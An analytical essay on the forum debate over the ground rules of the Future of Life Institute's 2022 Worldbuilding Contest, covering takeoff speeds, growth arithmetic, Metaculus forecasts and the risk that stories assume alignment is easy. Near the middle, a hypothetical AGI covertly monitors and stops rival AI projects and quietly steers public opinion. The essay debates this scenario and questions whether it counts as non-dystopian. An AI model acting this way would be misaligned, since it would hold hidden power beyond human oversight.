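# The forum debate over the premises of the Future of Life Institute's Worldbuilding Contest

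## The contest and its ground rules

The Worldbuilding Contest was a writing and art competition that the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks from powerful technologies, ran in the first half of 2022. FLI offered $100,000 or more in prizes for detailed, hopeful depictions of 2045. The rules required that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly the full range of human intellectual work, had existed for at least five years by then, and that the United States, the European Union and China were still the main powers, in rough balance. FLI announced the contest on the EA Forum, the discussion site of the effective altruism movement, and a number of readers there objected. Some thought such a world close to impossible, because AI that capable would soon remake everything or give decisive power to whoever controlled it. Others worried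 that the prize money would encourage stories in which the hard problem of getting AI to do what people intend happens to turn out easy, and that FLI might then use those stories to guide policy.

### The seven rules

Every entry had to fit the seven conditions in the Future of Life Institute's *FLI launches Worldbuilding Contest with $100,000 in prizes*, the post that started the argument:

1. The year is 2045.
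2. AGI has existed for at least five years.
3. Technology is advancing rapidly, and AI is "transforming the world sector by sector".
4. The US, the EU and China have kept up "a steady, if uneasy, power equilibrium".
5. India, Africa and South America are rising quickly as major players.
6. There have been no major wars or other global catastrophes, though challenges remain.
7. The world is "not dystopian" and the future looks bright.

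"AGI by 2045" is a loose summary of the rule. AGI had to have existed for five years by 2045, so it had to arrive by 2040, eighteen years after the contest opened. Entrants could choose an earlier date, but that made the rest of the task harder because the balance among the three powers then had to last longer.

How hard the second rule is to meet depends on what counts as AGI, which the launch post doesn't define. Anna Yelizarova, who coordinated the project, defined it on 9 February in a podcast episode, the Future of Life Institute's *Anthony Aguirre and Anna Yelizarova on FLI’s Worldbuilding Contest* (2022), as AI that is "at least as good as a human in every task". A system that could do most office work but was poor at original research would not qualify. An entrant who used this definition had to explain five years in which machines could do everything that AI researchers do. Someone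 working from the launch post alone could choose a weaker kind of AGI, which would make the rule much easier to meet.

The objections use a few other terms. Alignment is the problem of making an AI system pursue what its developers or humanity intend. Takeoff, which may be fast or slow, is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. One reason to expect a fast takeoff is recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build better AI, which then helps build still better AI. A singularity is a point at which technological change becomes so fast that the world after it is hard to predict or recognise. In a multipolar world several actors share power, while in a unipolar one a single actor or AI system dominates.

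FLI's rules do not mention takeoff or a singularity. But five years of AGI in a world that still has the same three great powers is hard to reconcile with a fast takeoff, and harder with a singularity some years before 2045. The fourth rule makes the world multipolar among states but leaves open whether one AI system dominates all the others. Alignment came up in the questions that entrants had to answer, not in the rules.

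### Plausible and probable

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) wanted worlds that were plausible and aspirational, but it told entrants that they did not have to describe the most probable future, because worldbuilding is not prediction. *Worldbuilding competition*, FLI's page about the contest, defines plausible worlds as believable and internally consistent, and allows them to be speculative. Anthony Aguirre, FLI's executive vice president, added on the podcast that a world should follow the laws of physics and have technology that makes sense for 2045. He described an aspirational world as "a world that we would like to inhabit".

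Probability ranks futures against one another, while plausibility, as FLI used the word, is more like a threshold. A future with one chance in ten could pass if it was internally consistent. FLI gave no minimum probability, so it was unclear whether a future with one chance in ten thousand could also pass. Forum commenters used different cutoffs. When one called a world without unexpected power upsets "a bit implausible", another disagreed, provided that "implausible" meant a chance below 5%.

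The Future of Life Institute gave entrants this latitude so that they could be as hopeful as possible, which would help show what sorts of worlds are desirable and perhaps how to reach them. But if the ground rules contradict each other, even a carefully written entry can't be believable. One of the first critics in the thread took this view, arguing that a story that obeyed the rules could not be plausible.

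### What entrants had to produce

An entry, or worldbuild, had four parts. The first was a timeline from 2022 to 2045 with at least two events and one figure, such as a rise in GDP, for each year. FLI would disqualify an entry that covered fewer than ten years and mark down one that covered fewer than 23. The second part was two short stories of 750 to 1,000 words, each following one person through a day in 2045. The third was written answers to 14 set questions, and the fourth was an original piece in a medium other than text, such as a picture, video or song. The parts had to fit together, so an institution invented for one of the answers might appear in a story.

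The media piece put some people off. One commenter was confident in their writing but expected to embarrass themselves at anything else, and another planned to feed prompts to an image generator until it produced something decent.

The first three questions matter most to the debate over the premises. FLI first noted that AGI had existed for years in the entrant's world and humans were still alive, then asked how, "given the risks of very high-powered AI systems", that world had kept AGI safe and controlled, "at least so far". The second question was whether the world had one AI system substantially more powerful than the rest, a few such systems, or many of similar ability. The third was "How has your world avoided major AI/AGI arms races and wars?"

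For the first question, entrants had to assume that AGI had stayed under control and explain only why. That is reasonable in a contest about good futures, but a critic would expect trouble there, because an entrant could simply answer that alignment turned out to be easy. Entrants also had little room for a better answer. Answers had to be under 250 words, except for one of up to 500 on who holds national decision-making power in the US, the EU and China. The stories and answers together could run to about 5,750 words, so the answer on AGI safety was less than a twentieth of the written work, excluding the timeline. Entrants could also address AGI safety in the timeline, the stories, or the answer on how countries govern new technologies. The remaining questions covered inequality, life expectancy among the richest and poorest, human rights in the US and one other country, a sector that AI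 had transformed, and how people find fulfilment.

The final entry form seems to have differed slightly. In *Timeline to 2045*, the entrant dw2 (2022) published answers to 13 questions, each with the 250-word limit. The AGI safety question still came first, in nearly the same words.

First prize was $20,000. There were two second prizes of $10,000, five third prizes of $2,000 and ten fourth prizes of $1,000, and the judges could award up to five more of up to $2,000 each. These add up to at most $70,000. The rest of the advertised sum was presumably for a team bonus. Aguirre said on the podcast that FLI would double the prize for a team of five, so each member would get two fifths of what a lone winner would. He thought the exercise would be more fun and more productive in groups, and an even split of a fixed prize would have discouraged teams.

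The contest opened on 1 January 2022. Entries closed on 15 April (Jones, 2022, *FLI April 2022 Newsletter*), and FLI counted 144 participating teams. Judges were to choose 20 finalists by 15 May. The public would then have a month to read the finalists' worlds and comment on them, and the judges would consider those comments when ranking the winners. FLI planned to name the winners on 15 June.

### What FLI hoped to get out of it

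The first of FLI's four goals was to encourage people to think about the future more positively. It complained that the media mostly show dystopias and that few people put effort into imagining a good outcome, although anyone who wants to steer a technology needs some idea of where to steer it. FLI was considering working with screenwriters and filmmakers to bring the winning worlds to a larger audience.

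The second goal was to inspire policy. Each entry described a route from 2022 to a desirable 2045, and FLI hoped the answers on safety and arms races would suggest measures it could investigate and possibly advocate. Aguirre recalled that 40 or 50 people at FLI's 2019 Augmented Intelligence Summit had built a future world under fairly similar ground rules. They came up with AI assistants that owe their users the kind of duty a doctor or lawyer owes a client, and the idea led to two published papers. This was the best evidence FLI had that worldbuilding can produce usable ideas. But whose interests an assistant should serve is a rather tractable question, so the summit is weak evidence about whether the same exercise would help with keeping AGI under control.

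FLI also wanted collaborators from outside its network, especially creative people, of whom it had few. In the *FLI January 2022 Newsletter* (2022), it therefore invited economists, film makers, students and science fiction enthusiasts as well as AI researchers.

The last goal was better messaging. FLI worried that a vivid picture of a disaster makes people respond to its mere possibility, regardless of its probability, and turn against the technology as a whole. The usual remedy is to pair the warning with something positive. FLI thought people needed to hear what they stand to gain, because telling them only that the risk can be reduced gives them no reason to accept any risk. But FLI did not think anyone had worked out in enough detail what a good future with AGI would contain.

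FLI meant to use the results in its policy work and public communication, so it mattered whether the worlds rested on sound assumptions. Forum readers would probably have argued less if the contest had only rewarded cheerful science fiction.

### Why 2045, and why so much stayed the same

On the podcast, Yelizarova said FLI chose 2045 because most listeners could expect to be alive then, which makes it easier to imagine than a remote century in which a writer can reinvent almost everything. She called the year a constraint to focus the exercise and said FLI might try a more distant date another time.

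Aguirre justified the exercise by appealing to agency. People get closer to their goals in life by having them, even when events go astray, but he thought societies had lately been drifting wherever technology and markets took them. He also compared a public that is shown mostly dystopias to a parent who imagines only what could go wrong. Parents have to imagine everything that could go wrong, but those who imagine nothing else will miss opportunities and be worse parents.

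FLI's rules on geopolitics followed from its decision to make AI the one big change. Aguirre and his colleagues kept the present centres of power to give entrants some grounding, though he agreed that people can imagine a world government or a world broken into countless small powers. He described leaving out wars and catastrophes as a little conservative and a little positive.

Aguirre acknowledged a "tension" between the premises. AGI would let machines do most jobs, including intellectual ones, and productivity would soar, yet the world was not supposed to be all that different from 2022. He said that part of the entrants' job was to resolve this tension by working out which events and institutions had kept AGI under control and stopped it from changing the world beyond recognition. FLI had said something similar in an edit to the launch post on 21 January. This reply partly answers the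 charge that FLI had simply overlooked the problem, but it doesn't address the objection that the tension can't be resolved.

### Who argued, and where

Nearly all of the argument took place in the 55 comments under the Future of Life Institute's post on the EA Forum. LessWrong, a related forum where users often discuss AI risk, had mainly links and posts by entrants.

Aguirre answered for FLI in the thread and said he was partly responsible for combining five years of AGI with a world that AI was still transforming sector by sector. Georgiana Gilgallon, FLI's director of communications, probably wrote the launch post. One commenter addressed the post's author by that title, and her account, ggilgallon, replied to a reader who had trouble with FLI's website. According to *Georgiana Gilgallon*, a profile from the existential risk research centre CSER, her role at FLI was to improve media narratives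 about extreme threats, which closely matches the contest's fourth goal.

The harshest critic, writing as Czynski, rejected all four goals, called the contest a "spectacularly terrible idea" and urged entrants to break the rules. Daniel Kokotajlo's criticism was milder but in some ways more damaging. He did not object to writing scenarios, and in 2021 he had published one himself, *What 2026 Looks Like*. He had meant to continue that forecast to AGI but lost his nerve and stopped at 2026. He liked the contest's demand for an appealing future but had doubts about how entrants would get there.

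On the other side, the alignment researcher Rohin Shah argued that the rules were workable for anyone who did not expect a very fast takeoff. The longest defence came from Jackson Wagner, who had no connection with FLI and joked that he had written enough comments to have entered the contest himself. He later entered, and in *Here are the finalists from FLI’s $100K Worldbuilding Contest* he recommended his favourites among the other finalists.

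## Whether the world could look familiar five years after AGI

The first critic under the Future of Life Institute's post thought two of the rules could not both hold. The critic expected superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability in nearly everything, within a couple of years of AGI, and a singularity at about the same time. They therefore thought it very unlikely that AI would still be spreading through the economy "sector by sector" by the fifth year. They also expected power to be more concentrated by then, but their argument didn't depend on this, because they thought even a future with several competing powers would be stranger than the rules allowed.

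Someone asked whether "sector by sector" might be an understated description of a singularity. The reply was no, because technology would advance very slowly soon after a singularity, when AI would already have made nearly all possible discoveries. If technology is still advancing rapidly five years after AGI, the singularity probably hasn't happened yet.

So the objection depends on how long after AGI the singularity comes. The contest's premise would fail if the gap were two years but could still hold if it were seven.

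### Czynski's stronger version

Czynski argued that the rules were incompatible with a takeoff of any speed. If AI contributed to its own improvement "on any scale", geopolitics would face moderate to major disruption, and many or all technology sectors would be revolutionized at once. Czynski thought a self-improving AGI would need months, and probably only weeks, to cause this, and that virtually every sector would change drastically within five years, and almost certainly within two.

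Czynski thought only one view of AI progress would fit the rules, that of Robin Hanson, an economist who has long argued against a sudden takeoff. In Czynski's summary, AI advances slowly as many developers build specialised modules, borrow from each other and combine the results, and the first AGI is soon followed by many others of about the same ability. Czynski objected that this did not match the record of machine learning, where most significant achievements had come from one company, DeepMind. Czynski added that Hanson himself expected slow progress to lead to an "Age of Em", in which the digital minds that matter are uploads, or emulations of human brains. The scenario would then break the third rule, because AI would not be transforming the world.

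Both complaints look weaker now. OpenAI already had GPT-3 in 2022, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google now compete to build the most capable models. As of October 2026, forecasters on Metaculus, a site that pools people's predictions, gave uploads a 0.5% chance of arriving before AGI. An entrant could accept Hanson's idea of gradual progress and leave out the uploads.

Anthony Aguirre, replying for FLI, denied that economically transformative AI must bring a singularity or a catastrophe within five years in every plausible world. Czynski answered that the objection didn't depend on that claim, since AI would break the third rule merely by transforming everything at once. That is correct, but the rule is loosely worded. Hospitals, building sites and software firms could all get access to the same AI on the same day and still change at very different speeds, because they face different regulations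 and have different equipment to replace. To rule this out, Czynski would have to assume an AGI that could also get past regulators and physical delays within a couple of years.

### Shah's calculation

Rohin Shah agreed that the rules were a problem for anyone confident in a very fast takeoff. He thought everyone else could work within them because "AGI" is a vague term. He expected AI to be very powerful seven years before the singularity, and suggested that an entrant could call that AI "AGI" and describe society five years later, with the singularity still two years away.

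Czynski was not persuaded, so Shah made his argument with numbers. He took his definition of slow takeoff from "Takeoff Speeds", a 2018 essay by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. In a slow takeoff, according to the definition as quoted by the research project AI Impacts, world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before it first doubles within one year. Christiano adds that, similarly, an eight-year doubling comes before a two-year doubling. Shah used the eight-year version.

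An economy that doubles in eight years grows by about 9% a year, since 2^(1/8) is roughly 1.09. One that doubles in two years grows by about 41%. Shah described 9% as roughly double the current rate, but it is more like two and a half times. Astral Codex Ten's *Metaculus Monday 2/8/21* (2021) gave the world economy's doubling time as 20 years, or about 3.5% growth a year.

Growth speeds up during the eight-year doubling, so Shah supposed that it reaches the 9% average about halfway through, and he called the AI of that moment AGI. The remaining four years and the two-year doubling that follows add up to six years. The singularity comes more than six years after AGI, because output would first have to start doubling every six months, so the scenario is consistent with the five-year rule.

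The result depends heavily on when in the eight-year doubling the entrant places AGI. If AGI arrives *t* years in, the shortest possible gap before the singularity is (8 − *t*) + 2 = 10 − *t* years.

| AGI arrives | Shortest gap to the singularity | The world five years after AGI |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years into the eight-year doubling | 7 years | The two-year doubling is about to start |
| 4 years in (Shah's example) | 6 years | Halfway through the two-year doubling |
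| 5 years in | 5 years | The two-year doubling is just ending |
| At the end of the eight-year doubling | 2 years | Possibly past the singularity |

If AGI arrives at the end of the eight-year doubling, the calculation guarantees only two years, so the rule can fail. AGI by Anna Yelizarova's demanding definition would probably arrive around then, since it is hard to believe that such AI would exist while the economy was growing at only 9%. Shah's solution therefore works best for an entrant who uses a weaker definition.

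Even in Shah's example, 2045 could be a strange year. If the two-year doubling starts as soon as the eight-year one ends, five years after AGI falls in the middle of it, with output growing by around 41% a year. The economy would be only about twice as large as when AGI arrived, and people might adjust to that easily, but growth would be the fastest in history and still speeding up. 2045 would be calmer if there were a longer pause between the two doublings.

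### Whether growth is the right measure

Part of the disagreement was about definitions. Czynski said even a "soft" takeoff would take less than five years, and Shah replied that Czynski was either very confident in a fast takeoff or using unusual definitions. But the terms had no single standard definition. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose definitions AI Impacts also quotes, had called a takeoff slow if it took decades or centuries, moderate if it took months or years, and fast if it took minutes to days. Czynski's soft takeoff would be moderate in Bostrom's terms, and Christiano's slow one could be too.

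Growth is also an awkward measure of AI progress. As *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* points out, AI can advance steadily for years while it is too small a part of the economy to show up in the total. Suppose AI accounts for 1% of output and doubles every year while everything else grows by 3%. Total growth starts at about 4%, and the first two-year doubling begins a little under six years later. No complete eight-year doubling has happened by then, so the takeoff is not slow by Christiano's test. Yet the two-year doubling ends nearly eight years after the starting point. An entrant could therefore satisfy the five-year rule without a slow takeoff in Christiano's sense, again provided that the early AI counts as AGI.

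Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) gives the clearest statement of the view behind the fast-takeoff objection. In this written discussion, Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI risk, responds to Christiano's essay. Yudkowsky expected economic growth to stay near 5% a year until AI abruptly killed everyone. He thought bureaucracy would keep most early AI from affecting the economy much, and that a system with 95% of the necessary technology might have less than 10% of the impact. His example was chimpanzees, which have most of the brain machinery that humans have but haven't got a tenth of the way to the Moon. Christiano argued that takeoff would be slow because developers can usually build a cruder version of a technology first, and a crude AGI would already change a great deal.

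If Yudkowsky is right, the eight-year doubling never happens and Shah's calculation doesn't apply, but the world would still look quite familiar until the last moment. Jackson Wagner suggested a similar entry in which a slow takeoff is heading for disaster by 2050 while people in 2045 see only one pleasant new invention after another. He thought this scenario quite likely but expected the judges to mark it down for not being aspirational.

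### The balance of power

Czynski's best reply to Shah was that even if the first doubling took eight years, it would cause massive disruption, and that the rules also required a steady balance between the US, the EU and China. Shah's calculation doesn't address the balance, because it covers total world growth and not how that growth is distributed. If two economies start out equal, and one grows at 9% a year because it has the best AI while the other grows at 3.5%, the first will be about 30% larger after five years, even before any military use of AI. China grew at roughly 9% a year for three decades after 1978, which is a large part of why the rules name it as one of the three main powers.

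The balance could still hold if all three powers got comparable AI at about the same time, or if the leader shared it, but an entrant would have to explain these extra assumptions. Someone who accepts every step of Shah's argument can still think the fourth rule improbable.

### Aguirre's defence and the Metaculus forecast

Aguirre wrote that FLI wanted a scenario that was "interesting (AGI) but not too interesting", and admitted that it was arguably a bit conservative about how much AGI would change. He described keeping the rest of the world similar as a way to vary one thing at a time, and FLI hoped to try more radical assumptions in later exercises. He added that superintelligence could arrive without a singularity, since the two are not by definition the same thing.

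AGI would affect armies, wages and trade, so the contest probably can't change one thing and hold the rest fixed, as a good experiment might. Holding the great powers steady is itself a strong assumption about what AGI does. It makes the exercise easier to write, as Aguirre intended, but doesn't make the imagined world more likely.

His main evidence that a five-year gap was possible was a forecast from Metaculus, which he had co-founded. He reported that it put the probability of a gap of more than 60 months at about 20%. He was probably referring to *After a (weak) AGI is created, how many months will it be* (casens, 2021), a question that casens put to forecasters on 30 December 2021, two days before the contest opened. It covers the time between a weak form of AGI and the first superintelligent AI. He may instead have meant an older question, *After a weak AGI is created, how many months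 will it be* (Metaculus, 2020), which ends with a "superintelligent oracle".

A commenter thought the forecasts were close to random. They argued that a bet on something so distant ties up a forecaster's credit for years, so only fools would make one. They added that people who expected AGI to transform the world would have even less reason to take part, since points on a forecasting site would be worthless after a singularity. Aguirre replied that Metaculus is not a prediction market and that its forecasters don't stake anything. He considered its forecasts a pretty good summary of what well-informed people thought, because many of its users were also effective altruists and most of its top forecasters knew the arguments.

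The commenter checked and apologised for the misunderstanding about staking. Their worry about track records holds up better. Metaculus was less than ten years old, so people who specialised in questions that wouldn't close for decades had no track record. The question from 2021 closes in 2150. Because Metaculus and effective altruism overlap, the forecasters knew the arguments, but their forecast also partly reflected the forum's own opinion.

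The forecast has since moved in Aguirre's favour. In July 2025 Metaculus showed a median gap of 29.9 months, with a 12% chance of a gap over 50 years. By late October 2026 the median was 28.1 months, and the middle half of the distribution ran from 8.45 to 117 months. The chance of a gap above 60 months is therefore between 25% and 50%, which is more than Aguirre claimed. The older question's upper quartile was also well above 60 months in 2025.

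But both questions measure the gap from weak AGI. The gap should be shorter if AGI means AI that matches humans at every task. The site's forecasts also don't fit together well. The median date for weak AGI is September 2027, and adding 28 months puts superintelligence in about January 2030. That is before the median date for the first general AI system on a stricter definition, which is November 2030. Medians from separate questions don't have to add up, but this mismatch is a reason not to rely on any one of them.

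Metaculus also has questions about the world five years after AGI, although few people have answered them. The median of 35 forecasts is that the world economy will grow 7.41% a year, far less than Shah's example could produce. On employment, 28 forecasters put the share of Americans in work at 39.7%, compared with around 60% now, so life could be unfamiliar even if the economy grew at a recognisable pace.

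### An AGI that takes it slowly

Daniel Kokotajlo proposed a scenario that would obey the rules without requiring slow progress in AI. In it, the AGI already has mature technology, but humans have asked it to release inventions gradually to spare them the shock. The AGI holds the real power, but it does what humans want, and they want the US, the EU and China to keep mattering, so it delegates many decisions to them. People gradually realise that they could delegate to other governments too, which is why Africa and South America are rising. Kokotajlo asked whether FLI would accept such an interpretation.

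Wagner thought this was exactly the work FLI was looking for, and one of the most plausible ways to meet the conditions. Aguirre, speaking at least somewhat for FLI, agreed with most of Wagner's comment. Wagner also mentioned a simpler possibility, in which AGI gets close to human ability and then stops improving, but he thought it very unlikely that progress would stop at such a convenient level.

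In a reply to Czynski, Wagner imagined inventing a perfectly aligned superintelligence and asking it for 15% economic growth a year for 30 years. The AI might leak designs for new technologies online and persuade countries to stay out of big wars. At 15% the economy doubles about every five years, which he thought most people would experience as change sector by sector. Over 30 years it would grow 66-fold. Wagner admitted that he had skipped the hard part, which is how anyone would gain perfect control of a world-dominating AGI.

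Czynski had two objections. The first was that growth on that scale would cause worldwide political change even if it came from ordinary technology. The second was that if a cautious first developer had its AGI do so little, a second or third developer would soon build another and use it with less restraint. Even if the later developers were just as modest, they would have different goals, and competition between their systems would bring back the chaos that the slow approach was meant to prevent.

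Another commenter thought Czynski had dismissed the story too quickly. The commenter argued that an AGI, unlike ordinary technology, might adjust its own effects to keep politics calm. It could also be in control while having little visible impact, and it should be able to prevent a second AGI easily and without attracting much attention.

That reply deals with the second developer, but it changes the kind of world described. The first AGI would have to watch every serious AI project, including those of rival governments, and quietly stop them. It would also need enough of a lead to do this before anyone caught up, which would be hard if several companies were close together. The US, the EU and China would keep their equilibrium because something much stronger enforced it. FLI's rules allow for that, but it is less clear whether a world where a hidden power steers public opinion also counts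 as "not dystopian". Still, Kokotajlo's story shows that the rules are not contradictory. It meets them even if AI itself advances very fast, though it assumes that alignment succeeded.

### What the evidence from 2026 adds

The most direct evidence about recursive self-improvement comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, an independent evaluator, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed some 80% of the current acceleration to AI. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the method, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other labs' models. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Google DeepMind reported no significant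 speed-up in its own progress in October, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). A month later, however, its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). He used the term for AI that helps scientists build its successors. In that loose sense, recursive self-improvement is already happening, but it has not brought the revolution in every sector that Czynski expected from it "on any scale". This counts against Czynski's most sweeping claim, but AGI could still have the effects Czynski described.

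Kokotajlo and his co-authors drew a much stronger conclusion from METR's estimate. Their *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead et al., 2026) forecast that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless there was a substantial deliberate slowdown. With AGI that early, the three powers in FLI's world would have to stay in balance for up to 18 years. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. In that case, automated research could lead to superintelligence within months, leaving no time for an eight-year doubling first, since one that began today would end in 2034. But METR measured a speed-up in research that people were still running, so any forecast of what follows AGI has to extrapolate from it. In October, before METR's report, the Metaculus forecasters gave at least a one-in-four chance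 of a gap longer than five years.

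## Whether the rules assumed away the hard part and misled readers

Even if AGI could leave the world recognisable for five years, entrants would still have to explain how people had kept it under control. Daniel Kokotajlo, who liked the requirement that the future be good, expected many entrants to rely on good luck.

In a comment under the Future of Life Institute's post, he argued that how well the arrival of AGI goes depends partly on what people do and partly on background variables that people can't choose. His examples were the difficulty of alignment, the speed of takeoff and the probability of warning shots, which are accidents bad enough to alert the world but not to destroy it. A writer who has to reach a good 2045 will find the job easier if these variables are favourable, and will tend to make them so even if other settings are more probable. The stories will then be more hopeful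 than reality, as FLI intended, but also wrong about many things that nobody can change, so anyone who treats them as a target will be planning for conditions that don't exist.

Requiring a good outcome pushes even careful writers toward assuming that alignment is easy, though it doesn't require that assumption. Suppose, using invented numbers, that alignment has a 20% chance of being easy, and that things go well 90% of the time if it is easy and 10% if it is hard. The total chance of a good outcome is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 26%, and easy alignment supplies 18 of those 26 points. Alignment is therefore easy in about 69% of the good futures, so an entrant looking for the most likely route to a good future would assume easy alignment. FLI's policy staff would then read mostly about the case where they are least needed, since things usually go well there anyway.

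### Optimistic stories about COVID

Kokotajlo compared the contest to asking people in January 2020 for optimistic stories about COVID, in which few people die and the economy barely suffers. He thought the writers would make the virus less infectious and deadly than it was, masks and vaccines more effective, and the public more willing to comply with lockdowns. Governments that based their plans on such stories might choose lockdowns harsh enough to do economic and psychological damage but too weak to control the virus.

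For example, if each infected person would normally infect 1.5 others, a lockdown that prevents 40% of infections lowers that figure to 0.9, and the outbreak shrinks. If the true figure is 3, the same lockdown lowers it only to 1.8, and the outbreak keeps growing. The country bears the burdens of the lockdown but only slows the epidemic. The lockdown would have to prevent more than two thirds of infections to make the outbreak shrink.

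The comparison also shows that the line between background variables and actions is blurry. Compliance with a lockdown depends partly on what governments tell people and whether governments pay them to stay at home. An agreement between the US and China could slow takeoff, and an entrant who wrote one into the timeline would be describing an action, although a difficult one. The difficulty of alignment is more clearly a background variable, because people can't decide how much effort the problem needs, even though they can decide how much to put in.

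### The remedy and FLI's response

Kokotajlo wanted FLI to explain the problem to contestants. He thought they should start from a realistic world and describe actions that steer it somewhere good. The actions could be very hard to carry out, because people can still usefully aim for something difficult. But he considered it cheating to reach a good outcome by setting takeoff speed and other variables to "easy mode," and he suggested FLI could announce that judges would mark such entries down harshly. He added that it was much more important to warn the people who would learn from the results.

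Another commenter thought the contest was more about describing a utopia than explaining how to solve alignment. But FLI wanted more than attractive pictures of 2045. Its first question to entrants was how their world had kept AGI safe, and it hoped to find policies in the answers.

The rules did leave room for harder assumptions. One commenter said they planned to enter using roughly Eliezer Yudkowsky's model, in which general agency emerges abruptly and is very difficult to align, inspect or contain. They saw nothing wrong with the requirements and had found it "kind of trivial" to explain five years of AGI without a singularity. Still, Kokotajlo was worried about the whole collection of stories, and one entrant who chooses the hard version for its own sake doesn't change what the prize rewards.

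For people who expected AGI to take longer, the 2040 deadline also made the problem harder, since it left less time to prepare. One entrant later said on the Future of Life Institute's podcast that AGI would probably progress much more slowly than in their story. They called it "extremely contrived" for AGI to come that fast and for people to handle it carefully enough to have more than a fraction of a percent chance of survival. This might be acceptable by Kokotajlo's standard, because people can be careful, however unlikely that is.

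Aguirre fully agreed that the interesting part was how things turn out well through agency rather than luck. He expected luck to play some part in any good outcome, but thought it less useful to focus on. He said FLI would think about adjusting the rules slightly to emphasise agency.

On 21 January 2022, FLI added a paragraph to the launch post to explain that it had designed the ground rules to focus entrants on how exactly people might avoid power upsets, wars and catastrophes as AGI arrives. FLI gave no reason for the edit, and it isn't clear that criticism prompted it. Commenters also wrote about power upsets, but they may have picked up the phrase from the new paragraph. The edit meets only part of Kokotajlo's request. Entrants are told to explain how people avoid disaster, but not to start from realistic conditions, so they could still give "alignment was easy" as their explanation.

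The rules don't seem to have changed. Aguirre and Anna Yelizarova went through the same seven rules on the Future of Life Institute's podcast in February. Yelizarova said FLI wanted people to feel more positive about the future, though "not in a naive way", and to see it as something worth working towards. That is close to what Kokotajlo wanted, but she was describing how FLI hoped to use the worlds afterwards. FLI's page about the completed contest has the same seven rules and nothing about realistic background conditions. Judges could still have marked down easy alignment as implausible, but FLI's definition of plausibility didn't require them to. A world where alignment is easy is internally consistent, and people who expect alignment to be easy will find it believable.

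The Future of Life Institute (FLI) gave the eventual audience a limited warning. In its introduction to *Imagine A World*, its podcast series about the eight winning entries, it said it was not endorsing any one idea. This is weaker than what Kokotajlo asked for. A listener learns that FLI isn't recommending a particular policy, but not that the policy might work only if alignment is easy.

FLI could also have asked whether each proposal would work if alignment were hard. That would have weeded out proposals that depend on alignment being easy, but it wouldn't have supplied the ideas that entrants had little reason to develop if they assumed the first AGI was safe, such as ways to stop an unsafe one.

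### Whether a familiar future is a lie

Czynski's objection was moral as well as practical. Czynski wrote in *All of Czynski's Comments + Replies*, "A positive vision which is false is a lie." Czynski argued that any truly good future would frighten people today, while the contest's rules allowed only futures that looked normal. On this view, every entry would be false, and FLI would be lying to the public if it used one in its messaging. Czynski thought it would be even worse if FLI came to believe the stories and set its priorities by them.

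FLI had complained that too little effort goes into imagining good futures with AGI. Czynski replied that plenty of people had tried, and that FLI just didn't like the results. According to Czynski, some of these futures failed in the same ways as older utopias, and the better ones were "appropriately terrifying".

The idea that a good future must be frightening comes from Yudkowsky's essay *Eutopia is Scary* (2009). Yudkowsky imagines bringing Benjamin Franklin to the early 21st century. Franklin would probably agree that life had improved, but would also be amazed, disgusted and frightened. Yudkowsky advises readers to imagine a better world in which they themselves would feel out of place. When he tried this, he realised he had designed all his earlier proposals to sound safe and reassuring. He also warns that most frightening things are bad, so making a story more alarming doesn't by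 itself make it more honest.

Franklin would have to travel more than 200 years, though, and the contest covered only 23. Someone from 1999 would have found parts of 2022 odd but probably wouldn't have been horrified. Czynski could answer that AGI would squeeze centuries of change into a few years. But then the charge of lying depends on a fast takeoff, and a reader who doesn't expect one has no reason to accept the charge.

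Czynski also thought that choosing projects based on "fictional evidence" would be harmful even if the rules were realistic. Yudkowsky had made the underlying argument in *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* (2007). He complained that when he tried to introduce the subject of advanced AI, more than half the time people first brought up the Terminator films, *The Matrix* or Asimov's robots. A summary that MinibearRex (2011) reposted in *[SEQ RERUN] The Logical Fallacy of Generalizing from Fictional Evidence* explains that authors invent and select their material to suit a story, so it isn't a representative sample of the real world.

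This is a good argument against treating the entries as data. If 100 entrants wrote that an international agency had prevented an AI arms race, that would be no evidence that such an agency could. The argument is weaker against looking for ideas in the entries, because FLI can assess an idea on its merits wherever it came from. For example, the idea of AI assistants with a duty to their users came out of FLI's 2019 summit, but it would be just as good or bad if it had come from somewhere else.

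"Lying" also seems too strong, because someone who presents an unlikely story as a story, and thinks it possible, isn't lying. FLI told everyone that worldbuilding was not prediction, and Aguirre believed many imaginable futures fitted the rules.

Czynski's complaint is more persuasive about messaging. If the benefits of AGI come with an upheaval that the stories leave out, people who tolerate the risk to get those benefits will have been misled about what they are accepting. One commenter saw a danger that readers would "over update" on such scenarios but doubted that it would be a huge problem. FLI's own worry that vivid dystopias distort people's sense of probability is a reason to take the danger more seriously, since vivid utopias could presumably do the same.

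### Wagner's replies

Jackson Wagner answered the objection that an honest picture of 2045 has to be terrifying by distinguishing 2045 from the final state of civilisation. If people solved alignment, he argued, they would probably ask AGI to take them to a radically better world slowly, so they could enjoy the improvements and adjust along the way. Kokotajlo accepted the distinction, which answers the objection at least if alignment has succeeded.

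He then asked what would follow if nobody could honestly describe a good distant future in appealing terms. He saw three options, all of which he thought immoral. An elite could lead humanity to that future without saying what it was. It could invent a pleasant future unrelated to the real one, which would be propaganda. Or it could stress the horror and strangeness of the real future so much that people demanded a different one.

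Wagner thought a rough description that conveyed the right general feeling was better than any of these. He thought comparing infinity to the stars in the night sky explained it better than comparing it to the apples that fit in a bucket. He also imagined telling America's Founding Fathers that people now sit in front of machines all day and eat packaged food from factories. This description is accurate, but it would mislead the Founders if knowing more about modern progress would have led them to approve of it overall.

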